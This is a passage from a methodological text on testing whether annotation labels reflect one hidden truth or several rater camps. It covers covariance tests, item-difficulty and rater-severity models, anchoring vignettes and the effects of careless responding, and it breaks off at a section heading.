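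The example is not a special case. For two camps of equal size and accuracy whose truths have correlation ρ, the ratio with squared edges on the diagonal is

(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

This ratio is 3 when ρ is 0.5, so two equal camps can disagree about a quarter of all items and still pass a cut-off of 3. A stricter cut-off of 5 would still pass camps that disagree about a sixth of the items. Smaller camps are even harder to detect. When everyone is equally accurate, a camp with a quarter of the raters or fewer passes the cut-off of 3 even if its truth is unrelated to the majority's. Its members' loadings would then be close to zero, so a researcher who also checked the loadings might notice the camp.

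A table can also depart from rank one when there is only one truth. Parisi and colleagues trained 33 machine-learning methods to predict the known correct labels in 17 datasets and treated the methods as raters. Where the methods' errors were close to independent, the first eigenvalue made up more than 80% of the total. In datasets where many of the methods were barely better than chance, the first two eigenvalues averaged 51.4% and 15.0%. They describe these matrices as "far from being rank one", similar to those with a cartel, yet the ratio of the two averages is 3.4, which would pass the eigenvalue-ratio test. In other datasets, clusters of similar items led many of the methods to make identical errors.

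Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, proposed replacing the eigenvalue ratio with a measure of how much better than guessing the estimated answers and competences predict what each person said. This measure is easier to interpret, but it can also be high when the labels come from two truths. Suppose that in our example the estimated answers are the truth shared by A and B. They match 90% of A's and B's labels and 65% of C's and D's, or 77.5% overall. Guessing would match 50%, so the single set of answers removes more than half of the errors.

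### Pairs that agree too much

Overall measures can hide a second truth because they average over all the raters. We can instead look for pairs of raters whose agreement the single-truth model doesn't explain.

Jaffe and colleagues do this without fitting the whole model. They score each pair of raters by combining it with every two of the remaining raters, calculating how far each set of four is from satisfying the equality of products, and adding up the absolute discrepancies. Under one truth, every score would be zero with unlimited data. In the two-truth example, the pair A and B scores 0.35, as does the pair C and D, while each mixed pair scores 0.17. Grouping together raters whose pairs have high scores recovers the two camps.

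They tested the score on 124 programs that detect mutations in DNA, with over 100,000 items and known correct answers. Computing the score doesn't require the correct answers, but high scores reliably pointed to pairs of programs that tended to err together. Allowing for groups of dependent programs also improved the combined labels. On one of the three mutation datasets, the error rate (averaged over the two classes) was 4.3% for majority voting, 2.3% for a method that assumed independence and 1.8% for their method. In simulations with 20 raters and 10,000 items, their method worked well when up to six raters formed a dependent group, but recovered the groups less well as that number rose toward ten.

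Jaffe and colleagues interpret a group as raters who follow the same imperfect source of information about a single truth. The covariances in our example fit that interpretation as well as they fit two truths, so finding a group does not establish that its members have a different correct answer. When errors are independent, a high correlation between two raters is strong evidence that both are accurate, and *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) still describes methods that rely on this inference to combine classifiers. The inference is unreliable within a group, because two of its raters can be highly correlated even when both are wrong.

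A more general version of the check starts from a fitted single-truth model. For each pair of raters, we count the items that received each combination of labels from them and compare each count with the model's prediction. We then square each difference, divide it by the predicted count, and add the results to get the pair's residual.

In the one-factor fit to our example, the predicted covariance of C and D is 0.147, so they should agree on 57% of items, but they agree on 68%. With 1,000 items the residual is about 47, and it would rarely exceed 4 by chance. For A and B, who influence the fit most, it is about 4. A large residual counts as a failure, but with many raters a few will be large by chance. For example, 50 raters make 1,225 pairs, and about 61 of those would exceed a 5% cut-off even if the model were correct. Simulating label tables from the fitted model gives a safer cut-off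 than the usual chi-square values, because the model was fitted to the same labels. A single rater who disagrees with the rest still produces no residual, because a lower accuracy explains all of that rater's agreements.

### Posterior predictive checks

Simulation can test more than pairs. Fitting a Bayesian model gives a range of plausible parameter values, called the posterior, and a posterior predictive check tests whether tables generated from the fitted model resemble the real one. We draw priors and confusion matrices from the posterior, use them to generate a hidden answer for each item, and generate a label for every cell that has one in the real table. After repeating this perhaps a thousand times, we calculate a statistic on each simulated table and on the real one. If the real value is larger or smaller than nearly all the simulated values, the model does not reproduce that feature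 of the data. The method also works for more complex models, such as the Bayesian consensus models of Oravecz, Anders and Batchelder, in which both raters and items vary.

The result depends heavily on the statistic, even when the labels and the model stay the same. Suppose we simulate tables of 1,000 items from the one-factor fit to our example. The average agreement over all six pairs is 65.9% in the simulated tables and 66.3% in the two-truth table, so the model passes. But the agreement of C and D alone centers on 57% in the simulated tables, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The observed 68% is about seven standard deviations higher, so the model fails.

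The second eigenvalue is a useful statistic for detecting camps. Comparing it with the second eigenvalues of simulated tables gives a cut-off suited to the actual numbers of raters and items, which replaces the three-to-one convention. Statistics that the model is fitted to match, such as how often each rater says yes, will nearly always pass. The checks also tend to be lenient in general, because they test the model on the same labels used to fit it.

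### Comparing one truth with two

The tests so far examine the single-truth model alone. We can also fit a rival model, such as one with two truths, and test whether any improvement in fit to the labels justifies its extra parameters.

The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference between the log-likelihoods of the two-truth and single-truth models. It is never negative, because the two-truth model always fits at least as well. To use it as a test, we need to know how large it gets when only one truth exists. The standard chi-square tables don't apply, because they assume that parameters are away from the edges of their possible ranges, and a single-truth model is a two-truth model in which the share of items on which the truths differ is zero, the lowest possible value. We therefore use a bootstrap. We generate many tables from the fitted single-truth model, fit both models to each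 one and record the statistic. If the real table's statistic exceeds 95% of the simulated ones, we reject the single truth at the 5% level.

Rejecting the single-truth model does not show that a second truth exists. The statistic will rise with any departure from the model that adding a second truth can partly fit, including unequal item difficulty and errors that raters share. A failure to reject may also mean that we chose the wrong alternative model. Expectation–maximization can stop at a poor local maximum, so a careless search for the larger model's best fit can miss a real improvement.

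Information criteria avoid the simulations by charging a fixed price per parameter. If a model has p free parameters, n observations and a maximized likelihood L, the two common criteria are

AIC = 2p − 2 log L

BIC = p log n − 2 log L

and the model with the lower value wins. With four raters, the single-truth model has 9 parameters. The model in which A and B follow one truth and C and D another has 11. AIC therefore prefers two truths if log L improves by more than 2, while BIC, with 1,000 items, requires an improvement of more than 6.9. It isn't obvious whether n should count items or labels, and if we count the 4,000 labels, the requirement rises to 8.3.

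Both criteria only rank the models we supply, so the best-ranked model can still fit badly. They also don't adjust for how we found the camps. There are 92,378 ways to divide 20 raters into two camps of ten, and the best of these divisions will fit somewhat better than a single truth by chance alone. A researcher who searches for the camps should test them on labels not used in the search.

### Two peaks on a single item

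All the tests above require a record of which rater gave which label. When raters answer on a scale, we can also check, without that record, whether each item's responses cluster around one value or several. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had about 50 people rate each of roughly 500 sentence pairs, using a slider to indicate how likely one sentence was to be true given the other. For each pair, they fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of several curves to some of the ratings, then compared how well each predicted the rest. About a fifth of the pairs had a substantial second peak.

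If all the raters were making small independent errors around one answer, we would expect one peak, so the result is evidence against that model for those items. It is weaker evidence that the raters form two consistent groups, because the test is run on each item separately and doesn't show whether the people in the second peak on one item are together again on the next. An ambiguous sentence could also produce two peaks among raters who have the same opinion. And ratings that pile up at the end of a slider have a lopsided distribution, so a second curve may improve the fit just by accounting for that.

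The method does not carry over to yes-or-no labels, because a split of 30 to 20 has no shape to examine.

### Three to five labels per item

Large labeling projects often collect only three to five labels per item, which gives the tests very little power to detect a second truth when one exists.

It is impossible to test for a single hidden truth when each item has three yes-or-no labels and there is no record of who gave them. The data are then the proportions of items with zero, one, two or three yeses, and only three of these are free because they sum to one. A single-truth model in which all raters share the same error rates also has three unknowns (the class prior and two error rates). If the raters are drawn at random from a large pool, this model can always reproduce the expected proportions, however the chance of a yes varies from item to item.

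Suppose a third of comments get a yes from 10% of people, a third from 50% and a third from 90%. Three labels per comment will follow the same distribution as they would if every comment had a correct answer and everyone were 83% accurate, so they can't reveal that some comments divide people evenly. Five labels allow only a weak test. Unanimous labels would occur on 41.4% of comments, while the model with 83% accuracy predicts 38.6%. With 1,000 comments, that difference is less than two standard errors, and refitting the model to the five-label counts would make it even smaller.

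Knowing who gave each label helps if the same raters meet often enough. The formula that Parisi and colleagues give for the sampling error of a covariance implies that, for raters who use both labels equally often, its variance is roughly

(1 − cov²) / S

where S is the number of items that both raters labeled. In our example, the second truth lowers a mixed covariance from 0.48 to 0.24. Even if we knew that it should be 0.48, we would need about 65 shared items for the drop to equal two standard errors.

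Few projects have that much overlap. If 1,000 items are each labeled by five raters drawn at random from a pool of 100, two given raters will share about two items. Reaching 65 shared items per pair would take about 32,000 items, or about 107,000 with three labels each. A pool of ten raters would need only about 300 items at five labels each. A few raters who each label many items are therefore much better for detecting camps than a crowd who each label a few, although ten people may not include every camp in the population.

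Rare labels make rater agreement even harder to distinguish from sampling noise. When 95% of items belong to one class, the correlation between two raters who are each right 90% of the time falls from 0.64 to 0.25, just as their kappa did. Distinguishing their agreement from noise as clearly as before then requires about six times as many shared items.

A researcher who already has a grouping in mind can pool pairs of labels within and between groups. The 1,000 items with five labels contain 10,000 pairs. If two camps of equal size are known in advance, about half of the pairs fall within a camp and half between camps, so each average covariance has a standard error of about 0.02. A drop from 0.48 to 0.24 would be easy to see. But this works only for the grouping that the researcher recorded.

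## Item difficulty and rater severity as causes of poor fit

A table of labels can fail a test of the single-truth model even when every item has one correct answer and every rater is trying to give it. The Dawid–Skene model assumes that a rater is equally likely to be right on every item with the same correct label. Real items usually vary in difficulty, since some comments are plainly abusive and others require the rater to recognize sarcasm.

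Suppose that five raters label a set of comments, and that each is right 95% of the time on the easy half and 55% of the time on the hard half. Any two of them agree on 90.5% of the easy comments and 50.5% of the hard ones, or 70.5% overall. A model with one accuracy for everyone matches that agreement rate at an accuracy of 82%. But it gets the splits among the five raters wrong:

| Split | Predicted by the model | In the data |
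|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 37% | 42% |
| 4 to 1 | 41% | 26% |
| 3 to 2 | 22% | 32% |

The data include some comments on which nearly all raters agree and others that divide them almost evenly, but a model with a single accuracy predicts an intermediate level of agreement for every comment. With 1,000 comments, the observed and predicted numbers of four-to-one splits would differ by about ten standard errors, so the model would fit badly even if each comment had only one true label.

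The tests based on pairs of raters would miss this failure. Every pair has the same covariance, 0.41, so all the products of covariances match and the table looks like the work of five mediocre raters. Those tests do react when difficulty affects some raters more than others. Let A and B be as above, and let C and D be experts who are 95% accurate on both halves. The covariance is 0.41 for A and B, 0.81 for C and D, and 0.45 for each mixed pair, which gives

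cov(A, B) × cov(C, D) = 0.41 × 0.81 = 0.33

cov(A, C) × cov(B, D) = 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.20

Two novices and two experts who report the same truth therefore fail the test in the same way as two camps with different truths.

### Ability and difficulty

One remedy is to give each item a difficulty of its own. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, proposed a model called GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties) for questions with two possible answers. The probability that rater j labels item i correctly is

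P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_j e_i))

Here α_j is the rater's ability, e_i > 0 is the item's ease, and 1/e_i is its difficulty. The formula applies a logistic curve to ability times ease, which turns the product into a probability. A rater with an ability of 2 is 95% accurate on an item with an ease of 1.47 and 55% accurate on one with an ease of 0.10. Doubling the rater's ability raises accuracy on the harder item only to 60%. A rater with zero ability is guessing, and one with negative ability tends to give the wrong answer, through malice or a consistent misunderstanding. Expectation–maximization estimates the abilities, difficulties and correct labels together.

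In one simulation, 50 raters labeled 1,000 images, half of them hard. Good raters were 95% accurate on the hard images and weak ones 54%, and everyone was always right on the easy ones. GLAD mislabeled 4.5% of the images, Dawid–Skene 8.4%, and majority voting 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to weak raters as 25 to 1, but with 48 good raters a majority vote would almost never be wrong, so the ratio was presumably reversed. Whitehill and colleagues also asked 20 crowd workers whether smiles in 160 photographs showed enjoyment or politeness. GLAD matched the labels of two certified experts on 78% of the images, compared with 72% for majority voting.

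These tasks suit the model because a smile either involves the muscle or does not. But GLAD defines difficulty more broadly. As an image's difficulty grows without limit, every rater's accuracy approaches 50%, and Whitehill and colleagues describe such an image as "very ambiguous". An item that divides raters for any other reason would get the same difficulty estimate.

### Discrimination and guessing

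GLAD resembles the models that test designers use to analyze exam questions, known as item response theory. Exam boards know the right answers, whereas with labels we have to estimate them too. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, combined the exam models with Dawid and Skene's separate error rates for each label. In their fullest model, the probability that rater j is right about item i is

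P(correct) = λ_i + (1 − λ_i) / (1 + exp(−δ_i (α_j − β_i)))

The rater has two values of the ability α_j, one for items whose correct label is yes and another for items whose correct label is no. The item has three parameters:

- β_i is its difficulty, which the model subtracts from ability.
- δ_i is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong raters from weak ones. If a rater's ability exceeds the difficulty by 1, raising the discrimination from 1 to 3 raises the accuracy from 73% to 95%. If the ability falls short by 1, the accuracy drops from 27% to 5%.
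- λ_i is the chance of getting the item right by guessing, which sets a floor under everyone's accuracy.

Without the guessing term, accuracy falls toward zero as difficulty grows. Most raters can therefore get a hard item wrong in this model, as with the question about who played Spartacus, whereas in GLAD difficulty can lower a rater's accuracy only to the level of guessing.

Han and colleagues compared 18 versions of the model, made by removing or equalizing some of these parameters, on two data sets. In the first, the same five dentists each marked roughly 4,000 dental X-rays as positive or negative for caries (tooth decay). The dentists agreed little and differed widely in how often they marked an X-ray positive. In the second, nearly 200 crowd workers each judged whether one sentence follows from the other in some of roughly 3,000 sentence pairs. The team ran posterior predictive checks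 on the number of positive labels each rater gave and the number each item received. A p-value near zero means that tables simulated from the model almost never resembled the real one on the feature being checked.

| Model, fitted to the X-rays | p-value, yeses per rater | p-value, yeses per item |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | 0.462 | below 0.001 |
| Adding difficulty | 0.468 | 0.218 |
| Adding difficulty and discrimination | 0.046 | 0.289 |
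| Adding difficulty, discrimination and guessing | 0.120 | 0.01 |

Dawid–Skene reproduced how often each dentist said yes, but not how many yes votes individual X-rays received. It failed the same way in the five-rater example. Models with discrimination or guessing but no difficulty also failed on the X-rays, as did every model that gave a dentist the same accuracy on decayed and healthy teeth. Han and colleagues count the last three models in the table as passing. But with a 5% cut-off on both features, only the simplest of the three passes, and the fullest model is clearly rejected on yes votes per X-ray.

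Han and colleagues plotted the number of yes answers each sentence pair received. Dawid–Skene predicted too many pairs with a middling number, and the fullest model predicted too few. The model with difficulty alone and the one with difficulty and discrimination came closer to the observed counts, though this is weaker evidence of fit than passing a statistical test.

They say the second most common use of these models is estimating prevalence, such as the share of X-rays that show decay. However, they don't publish prevalence estimates from the competing models, so we can't say how much the choice of model mattered for the dentists. The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose five equally good dentists rate three groups of X-rays. Obvious decay appears in 10% of the X-rays, and each dentist flags 95% of these. Another 80% look healthy, and each dentist flags 5% of them. The remaining 10%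 show a faint mark, and each dentist flags 30% of those. With plenty of data, Dawid–Skene would estimate that about 11% of the X-rays show decay. If the faint marks are early decay, the true figure is 20%.

A model that includes item difficulty can treat the faint marks either as decay that is hard to see or as harmless shadows that are hard to dismiss. In the second case, the true figure is 10%. Both descriptions imply exactly the same votes from these dentists, so a good fit does not tell us which is correct. Choosing between them requires either the model's assumptions about how difficulty varies or a better test for decay.

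### How difficulty can hide a difference of opinion

In the five-rater example, the labels would look the same if the hard comments had no correct answers and opinion on each split 55 to 45, as long as the people on each side changed from comment to comment. A single-truth model that includes item difficulty would fit these labels perfectly, but it would treat divided public opinion as hard questions whose right answers raters have trouble finding.

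The shifting membership matters less because the model can also fit two fixed camps. Suppose 60% of the raters have an ability of 4 and the other 40% an ability of 0, with no discrimination or guessing terms. On an easy comment with a difficulty of −3, both camps are at least 95% accurate. On a hard comment with a difficulty of 2, the first camp is 88% accurate and the second 12%. The labels would look the same if the camps agreed about some comments and took opposite sides on others, a pattern that a plain Dawid–Skene model can't fit. A model with a difficulty parameter can fit it by representing the minority camp as weak raters who tend to get the same hard comments wrong.

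Three camps of raters would be harder for the model to fit. If each camp dissents from the other two on a different set of comments, no ranking of raters by ability explains which raters are wrong on which comments, and pairs within each camp would still agree more often than the model predicts. GLAD has the same limitation because it summarizes each rater by a single ability. *Exploiting Structure in Crowdsourcing Tasks via Latent Factor Models*, by three of GLAD's developers (Ruvolo, Whitehill and Movellan), lists the inability to model interaction effects as one shortcoming of existing methods.

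Rejecting a single truth is more informative when the model includes item difficulty, because uneven items are then a less likely explanation for the poor fit. A good fit becomes less informative, since the contested comments may be among the items with high estimated difficulty. A project that discards its hardest items would then lose those comments. Reading the items first is a sensible precaution, because a blurred photograph and a joke about religion can have the same difficulty estimate. Some researchers instead look for groups of raters who find different items difficult, which requires a model with more than one truth.

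### Raters who draw the line in different places

Raters can also disagree while ranking every item identically. Suppose two raters rank ten comments in the same order from mild to vicious, but one marks the worst three as offensive and the other marks the worst six. They agree on seven of the ten and have a kappa of only 0.44. They differ in severity, a rater's stable tendency to place the cut-off higher or lower than others do.

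Differences in severity alone can make raters appear to fall into camps. Suppose four raters rank all comments in the same order and mark the worst 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% as offensive. The covariance is 0.48 between the first and second raters and between the third and fourth, but 0.32 between the first and third and between the second and fourth. The first two covariances multiply to 0.23 and the last two to 0.10, so the table fails the test for a single truth, which requires equal products. A model with item difficulty would also misdescribe these raters, because it would treat the comments between the highest and lowest cut-offs as hard, although all four raters decide them easily.

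The usual way to estimate severity is the many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician John Michael Linacre developed in the late 1980s for exams that human judges mark. The model replaces the hidden label with a position on a continuous scale. When rater j answers question q about comment i on a graded scale, the log odds of choosing answer k over the next lower answer are

log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ_i − d_q − s_j − τ_k

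The first term, θ_i, is the comment's position, which for hate speech means how hateful it is. The question's difficulty, d_q, is high when only very hateful comments get a high answer, as with a question about genocide. The rater's severity is s_j. A severe rater is less likely to call a comment hateful; the term comes from exams, where severe judges give low marks. Finally, τ_k is the extra difficulty of moving up to answer k.

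For a yes-or-no question with d_q and τ_k set to zero, a rater of severity 0 says yes to a comment at θ = 1 with probability 73%, while a rater of severity 2 says yes with probability 27%. With only a few raters per comment, the majority label would depend heavily on who those raters were.

In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (2020), Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues applied the model to 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They hired 10,000 crowd workers in the United States and asked them graded questions about topics such as insult, dehumanization and violence instead of relying on a single verdict of "hate speech". Four raters scored each comment. Each rater saw 20 of these comments plus 6 from a shared reference set, chosen to span the scale from supportive to genocidal. The overlap between raters is essential because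 we couldn't otherwise tell whether one group was more severe than another or had seen milder comments.

Kennedy and colleagues say that raters with very different severities should give the same comment different ratings, so they don't treat disagreement between raters as a sign of poor quality. They look instead at whether each rater is consistent. They estimate the comment scores after taking severity into account, and remove raters with low estimated response quality.

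The model still contains a single truth because it assumes one order of comments for everyone. Kennedy and colleagues chose a Rasch model partly because they require a more hateful comment always to have a higher probability of a more hateful answer. The model cannot represent a careful rater who thinks that mockery of religion is worse than mockery of nationality when most raters think the reverse. Such a rater's answers would fit badly, much as inattentive answers do, so removing poorly fitting raters risks removing some careful raters who disagree with the majority.

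### Separating the cut-off from the content

We can compare two raters' cut-offs directly by asking both to label the same fixed examples. Survey researchers call such examples anchoring vignettes, and Gary King and colleagues introduced the method in 2004. In one of their surveys, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did. The respondents then rated short descriptions of fictional people with more or less political influence. When the researchers compared respondents' own answers with those ratings, the order of the two countries reversed.

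For comments, we might choose three vignettes of increasing harshness. One rater scores them 1, 3 and 4 for offensiveness, and another scores them 2, 4 and 5. If the first rater gives "Whatever you say, boss" a 3 and the second gives it a 4, both rate it level with the middle vignette, so their scores differ because they use the scale differently. If the second rater instead gives it a 2, they disagree about the comment itself.

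The method assumes that raters use the same cut-offs for the vignettes as for everything else, and that they all see the same level of offense in each vignette. The second assumption is hard to defend for hate speech. If the people targeted by a slur in a vignette consider it more harmful than others do, the correction treats their judgment as a habit of using high numbers and subtracts it from all their other answers. Kennedy and colleagues' reference comments link the raters in a similar way and raise the same problem, although their model uses all of a rater's answers to estimate severity.

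Test designers have a related tool called differential item functioning. An exam question functions differentially if students from two groups have the same ability but different chances of answering it correctly. For labels, we compare groups of raters after allowing for severity:

log odds of yes = θ_i − s_j + γ_i G_j

G_j is 1 for raters in the second group and 0 for the others, and γ_i is the second group's extra tendency to say yes to item i. If the second group's log odds of saying yes are 0.5 higher on every comment, a lower cut-off explains the whole difference. If one third of the comments contain slurs, and the second group's log odds are 1.5 higher on those and equal on the rest, the average difference is still 0.5, but no single cut-off could produce this pattern.

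The labels determine the γ_i only up to a constant, because we can add the same amount to every γ_i and to the severity of everyone in the second group without changing any prediction. A group that finds every comment more hateful therefore looks exactly like a group with a lower cut-off. To tell the two apart, we have to assume that the groups see certain comments alike or that their differences average to zero. The test can show that the groups differ more about some comments than others, but it can't show that a uniform difference is only a difference in cut-off.

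Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, ran a version of this test on Kennedy and colleagues' data to see whether a rater's severity changes with the group a comment targets. They fitted one model to comments targeting Black people and another to comments targeting white people, holding the difficulty parameters fixed so that the scales matched. A rater's "lean" was their severity on comments targeting white people minus their severity on comments targeting Black people. For Black raters, the median lean was 0.35, which means that the odds of moving up one answer were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black, other things equal. A probability of 50% for a white target would rise to 59% for a Black target. For white raters the factor was 0.97, or almost no lean.

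A fixed cut-off can't explain why Black and white raters had different leans. Unequal knowledge of slurs is also a less likely explanation than usual, because the labeling page underlined known slurs and showed which group each might refer to. But the leans varied widely within both groups, and most of the adjustments for individual raters were not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 4,276 raters in the comparison averaged at most about six ratings of such comments each, so the data are much stronger evidence of a difference between the groups than of any one rater's lean.

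### A bias to remove or a view to keep

Kennedy and colleagues call severity "survey interpretation bias" and regard removing it as a main advantage of their method. Their reasoning is strongest when the aim is to rank comments, because a comment should not score as more hateful just because it happened to get four lenient raters. A continuous score also lets a platform choose a threshold later, or use several thresholds for different penalties.

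Sachdeva and colleagues, who include Kennedy, refuse to call these patterns bias, because the word implies a correct label from which the rater has departed. They call them "sensitivity" instead, and consider it desirable when it supports minority groups that hate speech targets. But they say "not all annotator sensitivity is warranted", and reject sensitivity that favors positions reinforcing white supremacy. The severity estimates would look the same in either case, so the distinction depends on a moral judgment about the raters' reasons. The team's vocabulary has also shifted. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes the same data set as measuring hate speech while adjusting for annotators' "perspectives", though this adjustment still removes the influence of those perspectives from the score.

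Removing the raters' cut-offs loses nothing if the labels are used to judge which of two comments is worse, but it matters if they are used to decide whether a comment should stay online, because the cut-off is then most of what people disagree about. A corrected score also needs a zero point, and a common choice is the average severity of the raters. Treating every score above zero as "hateful" then means adopting the average cut-off of one pool of American crowd workers, which would change if different people were hired.

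Raters may use different cut-offs because they interpret a label differently. If one rater took "offensive" to mean "I would be upset" and another took it to mean "a moderator should delete this", their severities could differ as much as those of two raters who disagree about how much rudeness people should have to tolerate. A project can test for this by defining the term and asking new raters from the same pool. If the gap came from the wording, it should shrink.

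Researchers can also use severity estimates to make predictions. Kennedy and colleagues trained a neural network to predict each rater's answers from the text of the comment and the rater's estimated severity. Such a network can predict how a lenient rater and a severe one would each answer, so a platform could see how many people would object to a comment at each cut-off. But it represents each rater by a single severity score, which can't describe a rater whose severity depends on whom the comment targets.

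## How careless labeling looks in the data

Careless raters are common. *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, reports that 5% to 15% of survey responses may show notable inattention, and that far more may show it for part of a survey. Whether careless raters make a single-truth model fit badly depends on how they answer when they aren't reading.

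### Careless answers that leave the fit intact

The labels of a rater who clicks at random have zero covariance with everyone else's. Every product of covariances that includes this rater is zero, so the products still match and the data pass the test for a single truth. The Dawid–Skene model then gives this rater's labels little weight, as it does those of the spammer in Phrase Detectives.

Raters who read only some of the items do little more harm, provided they skip items at random. Suppose a rater is 90% accurate when reading but reads only 60% of the comments and guesses on the rest. Their edge (twice their accuracy minus one) falls from 0.8 to 0.48, and their covariance with every other rater shrinks by the same 40%. The model fits as well as before and correctly estimates their accuracy as 74%.

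A rater who gives every comment the same label also has zero covariance with every other rater. But two raters who mark everything "not offensive" agree on every comment, so a method that groups raters by how often they agree will put them together.

Other careless raters follow a pattern. *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting* gives the example of someone who answers 1-2-3-4-5 over and over. With yes-or-no labels, the equivalent is alternating between yes and no. If everyone sees the comments in the same order, two alternating raters match on every comment or on none, and their covariance is 1 or −1. Showing each rater the comments in a different random order makes alternating as harmless as guessing. It also stops tired raters from all guessing on the same final comments, which would make those comments look difficult.

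### Shared defaults

Carelessness breaks the model when raters skip the same items. Suppose A and B don't read the longest 30% of comments and mark them all "not offensive". They are 90% accurate on the rest, and half of the comments of any length are truly offensive. Each rater is right on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78% of comments, which is an edge of 0.56. If their errors were independent, the covariance of their labels would be 0.56² = 0.31.

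Their actual covariance is about twice that. With labels coded +1 and −1, the product of their two labels is always 1 on the long comments and averages 0.64 on the others. Each rater's average label is −0.3, so

cov(A, B) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.64 − (−0.3)² = 0.66

Now add C and D, who read everything and are 90% accurate. Their covariance is 0.64, and each mixed covariance is 0.56 × 0.8 = 0.45, which gives

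cov(A, B) × cov(C, D) = 0.66 × 0.64 = 0.42

cov(A, C) × cov(B, D) = 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.20

The table fails the test for a single truth. Two camps of attentive raters would produce the same covariances if each camp were about 90% accurate on its own truth and the two truths differed on about 15% of comments. A and B also mark fewer comments offensive than C and D do, but a camp that tolerated more rudeness would do the same.

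Having A and B label the comments again might not help, because out of habit they would give every long comment the same default label as before. On the comments they read, they would repeat their label only 82% of the time if they made independent mistakes each time, so they would look more certain about the comments they hadn't read.

If all the raters share the default, the failure disappears. Every pair then has a covariance of 0.66, all the products match, and the model takes "not offensive" as the true answer for the long comments. It would estimate that the raters are about 93% accurate, although they are right only 78% of the time.

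Some survey evidence suggests that careless people share default answers. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, gave 1,112 Turkish university students a questionnaire with an item that told them to choose "Neutral". Of the 126 who chose something else, 122 chose "Agree" or "Strongly agree", compared with the roughly 63 expected from random clicking among the four wrong options. The check couldn't catch anyone who habitually chose the midpoint, so it may have missed another shared default.

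*Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes how such habits could form. Some respondents read the instructions or the first few items, decide what the questionnaire is about, and answer the rest based on that expectation. Raters who see the same mild comments first could form the same expectation.

Raters who paste the items into the same language model take a more extreme version of this shortcut. If the model is 85% accurate and always gives the same output for the same comment, two such raters have a covariance of 1, while their accuracy implies 0.49. They could also pass many attention checks, because the model would follow the instructions in those checks.

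### False correlations and false groups

Most survey research on careless answering correlates questions across people, whereas tests for a single truth correlate raters across items. The same habit can therefore be harmless in one analysis and damaging in the other. For example, if some people answer 5 to everything and others answer 1 to everything, any two questions will correlate strongly across those people, even though the answers of any two of those people have zero covariance across questions.

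*Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* reports an extreme case. Students who felt more anxious normally felt less relaxed, but the two ratings correlated at 0.94 to 1.00 in the roughly 1% of assessments where a student gave nearly the same answer to every question. Although such uniform answers make a high correlation almost inevitable, the result shows how far people can answer out of habit rather than according to what the questions ask.

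Careless people can also create correlations by having a different average from everyone else. Suppose a share p of the sample is careless, and their average is higher than the attentive average by d₁ on one scale and d₂ on another. Even if the scales are unrelated within each group, their covariance in the whole sample is

p (1 − p) d₁ d₂

If 15% of respondents are careless and score 1.5 standard deviations higher than attentive people on two otherwise uncorrelated scales, the scales correlate at about 0.22. Huang, Liu and Bowling (2015) explain in *Insufficient Effort Responding* that careless answers tend to average out near the middle of the scale, so the gap is large when attentive people's answers are far from the middle. They found this pattern in a personality questionnaire and in a simulation, and showed with a sample of employees that it can distort the relationship between two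 measures.

Questions about rare symptoms show the effect of careless answers clearly, because most attentive people score near zero. *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures* (Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues, 2023) simulated a sample in which 15% of people answered carelessly. Symptom scores and accuracy on an unrelated task correlated at −0.31 when the symptom was rare and −0.01 when it was common.

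They then tested 386 online participants, of whom 22% gave an impossible or very unlikely answer to at least one check question. These people averaged 10.7 on a depression scale, compared with 4.8 for everyone else. Without screening, depression scores correlated with many measures of performance on a learning task. Removing the people who failed the checks eliminated those correlations, while removing the same number of people at random mostly did not. Larger samples made false positives more likely unless very few people were careless, because the gap between careless and attentive participants stays the same while sampling noise shrinks.

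The same arithmetic can create a false group of raters. Suppose 1,000 raters say whether they belong to a group that makes up 2% of the population, and 100 of them click at random throughout. About 50 of the random clickers will claim membership, along with 18 of the 900 attentive raters. If attentive raters mark 10% of comments offensive and random clickers mark 50%, the apparent group will mark about 39% offensive and everyone else about 12%. A researcher could easily conclude that the group is unusually sensitive to offense, even though its real members label as other attentive raters do.

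People's habits in using a rating scale can also produce false correlations. In *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health*, Sarna, Dar and Mazor (2026) reanalyzed three large online studies in which people reported psychiatric symptoms and rated their confidence in simple decisions. People who tended to give high ratings on the questionnaires also reported more confidence, with correlations from 0.19 to 0.31. To test whether symptoms explained this, the researchers compared ordinary questions with reversed ones, such as "I feel pleasant" on an anxiety scale. If the link were real, both kinds should correlate equally with confidence once the reversed scores are flipped. In the study with the strongest correlation, the average correlations were 0.13 for ordinary questions and −0.04 for reversed ones. A labeling project could run a similar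 check by sometimes asking whether a comment is acceptable instead of whether it is offensive.

Reversed questions can also create a false factor, the closest survey equivalent of a false second truth. Ertuna and colleagues describe simulations in which 10% of respondents answered reversed questions carelessly, which was enough for factor analysis to reject a correct one-factor model and find an extra factor that reflected only the wording. The effect was smaller in their own data. Removing the 126 students who failed the check raised a standard index of fit from 0.897 to 0.910, just above the usual passing threshold of 0.90.

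### Two models of spamming

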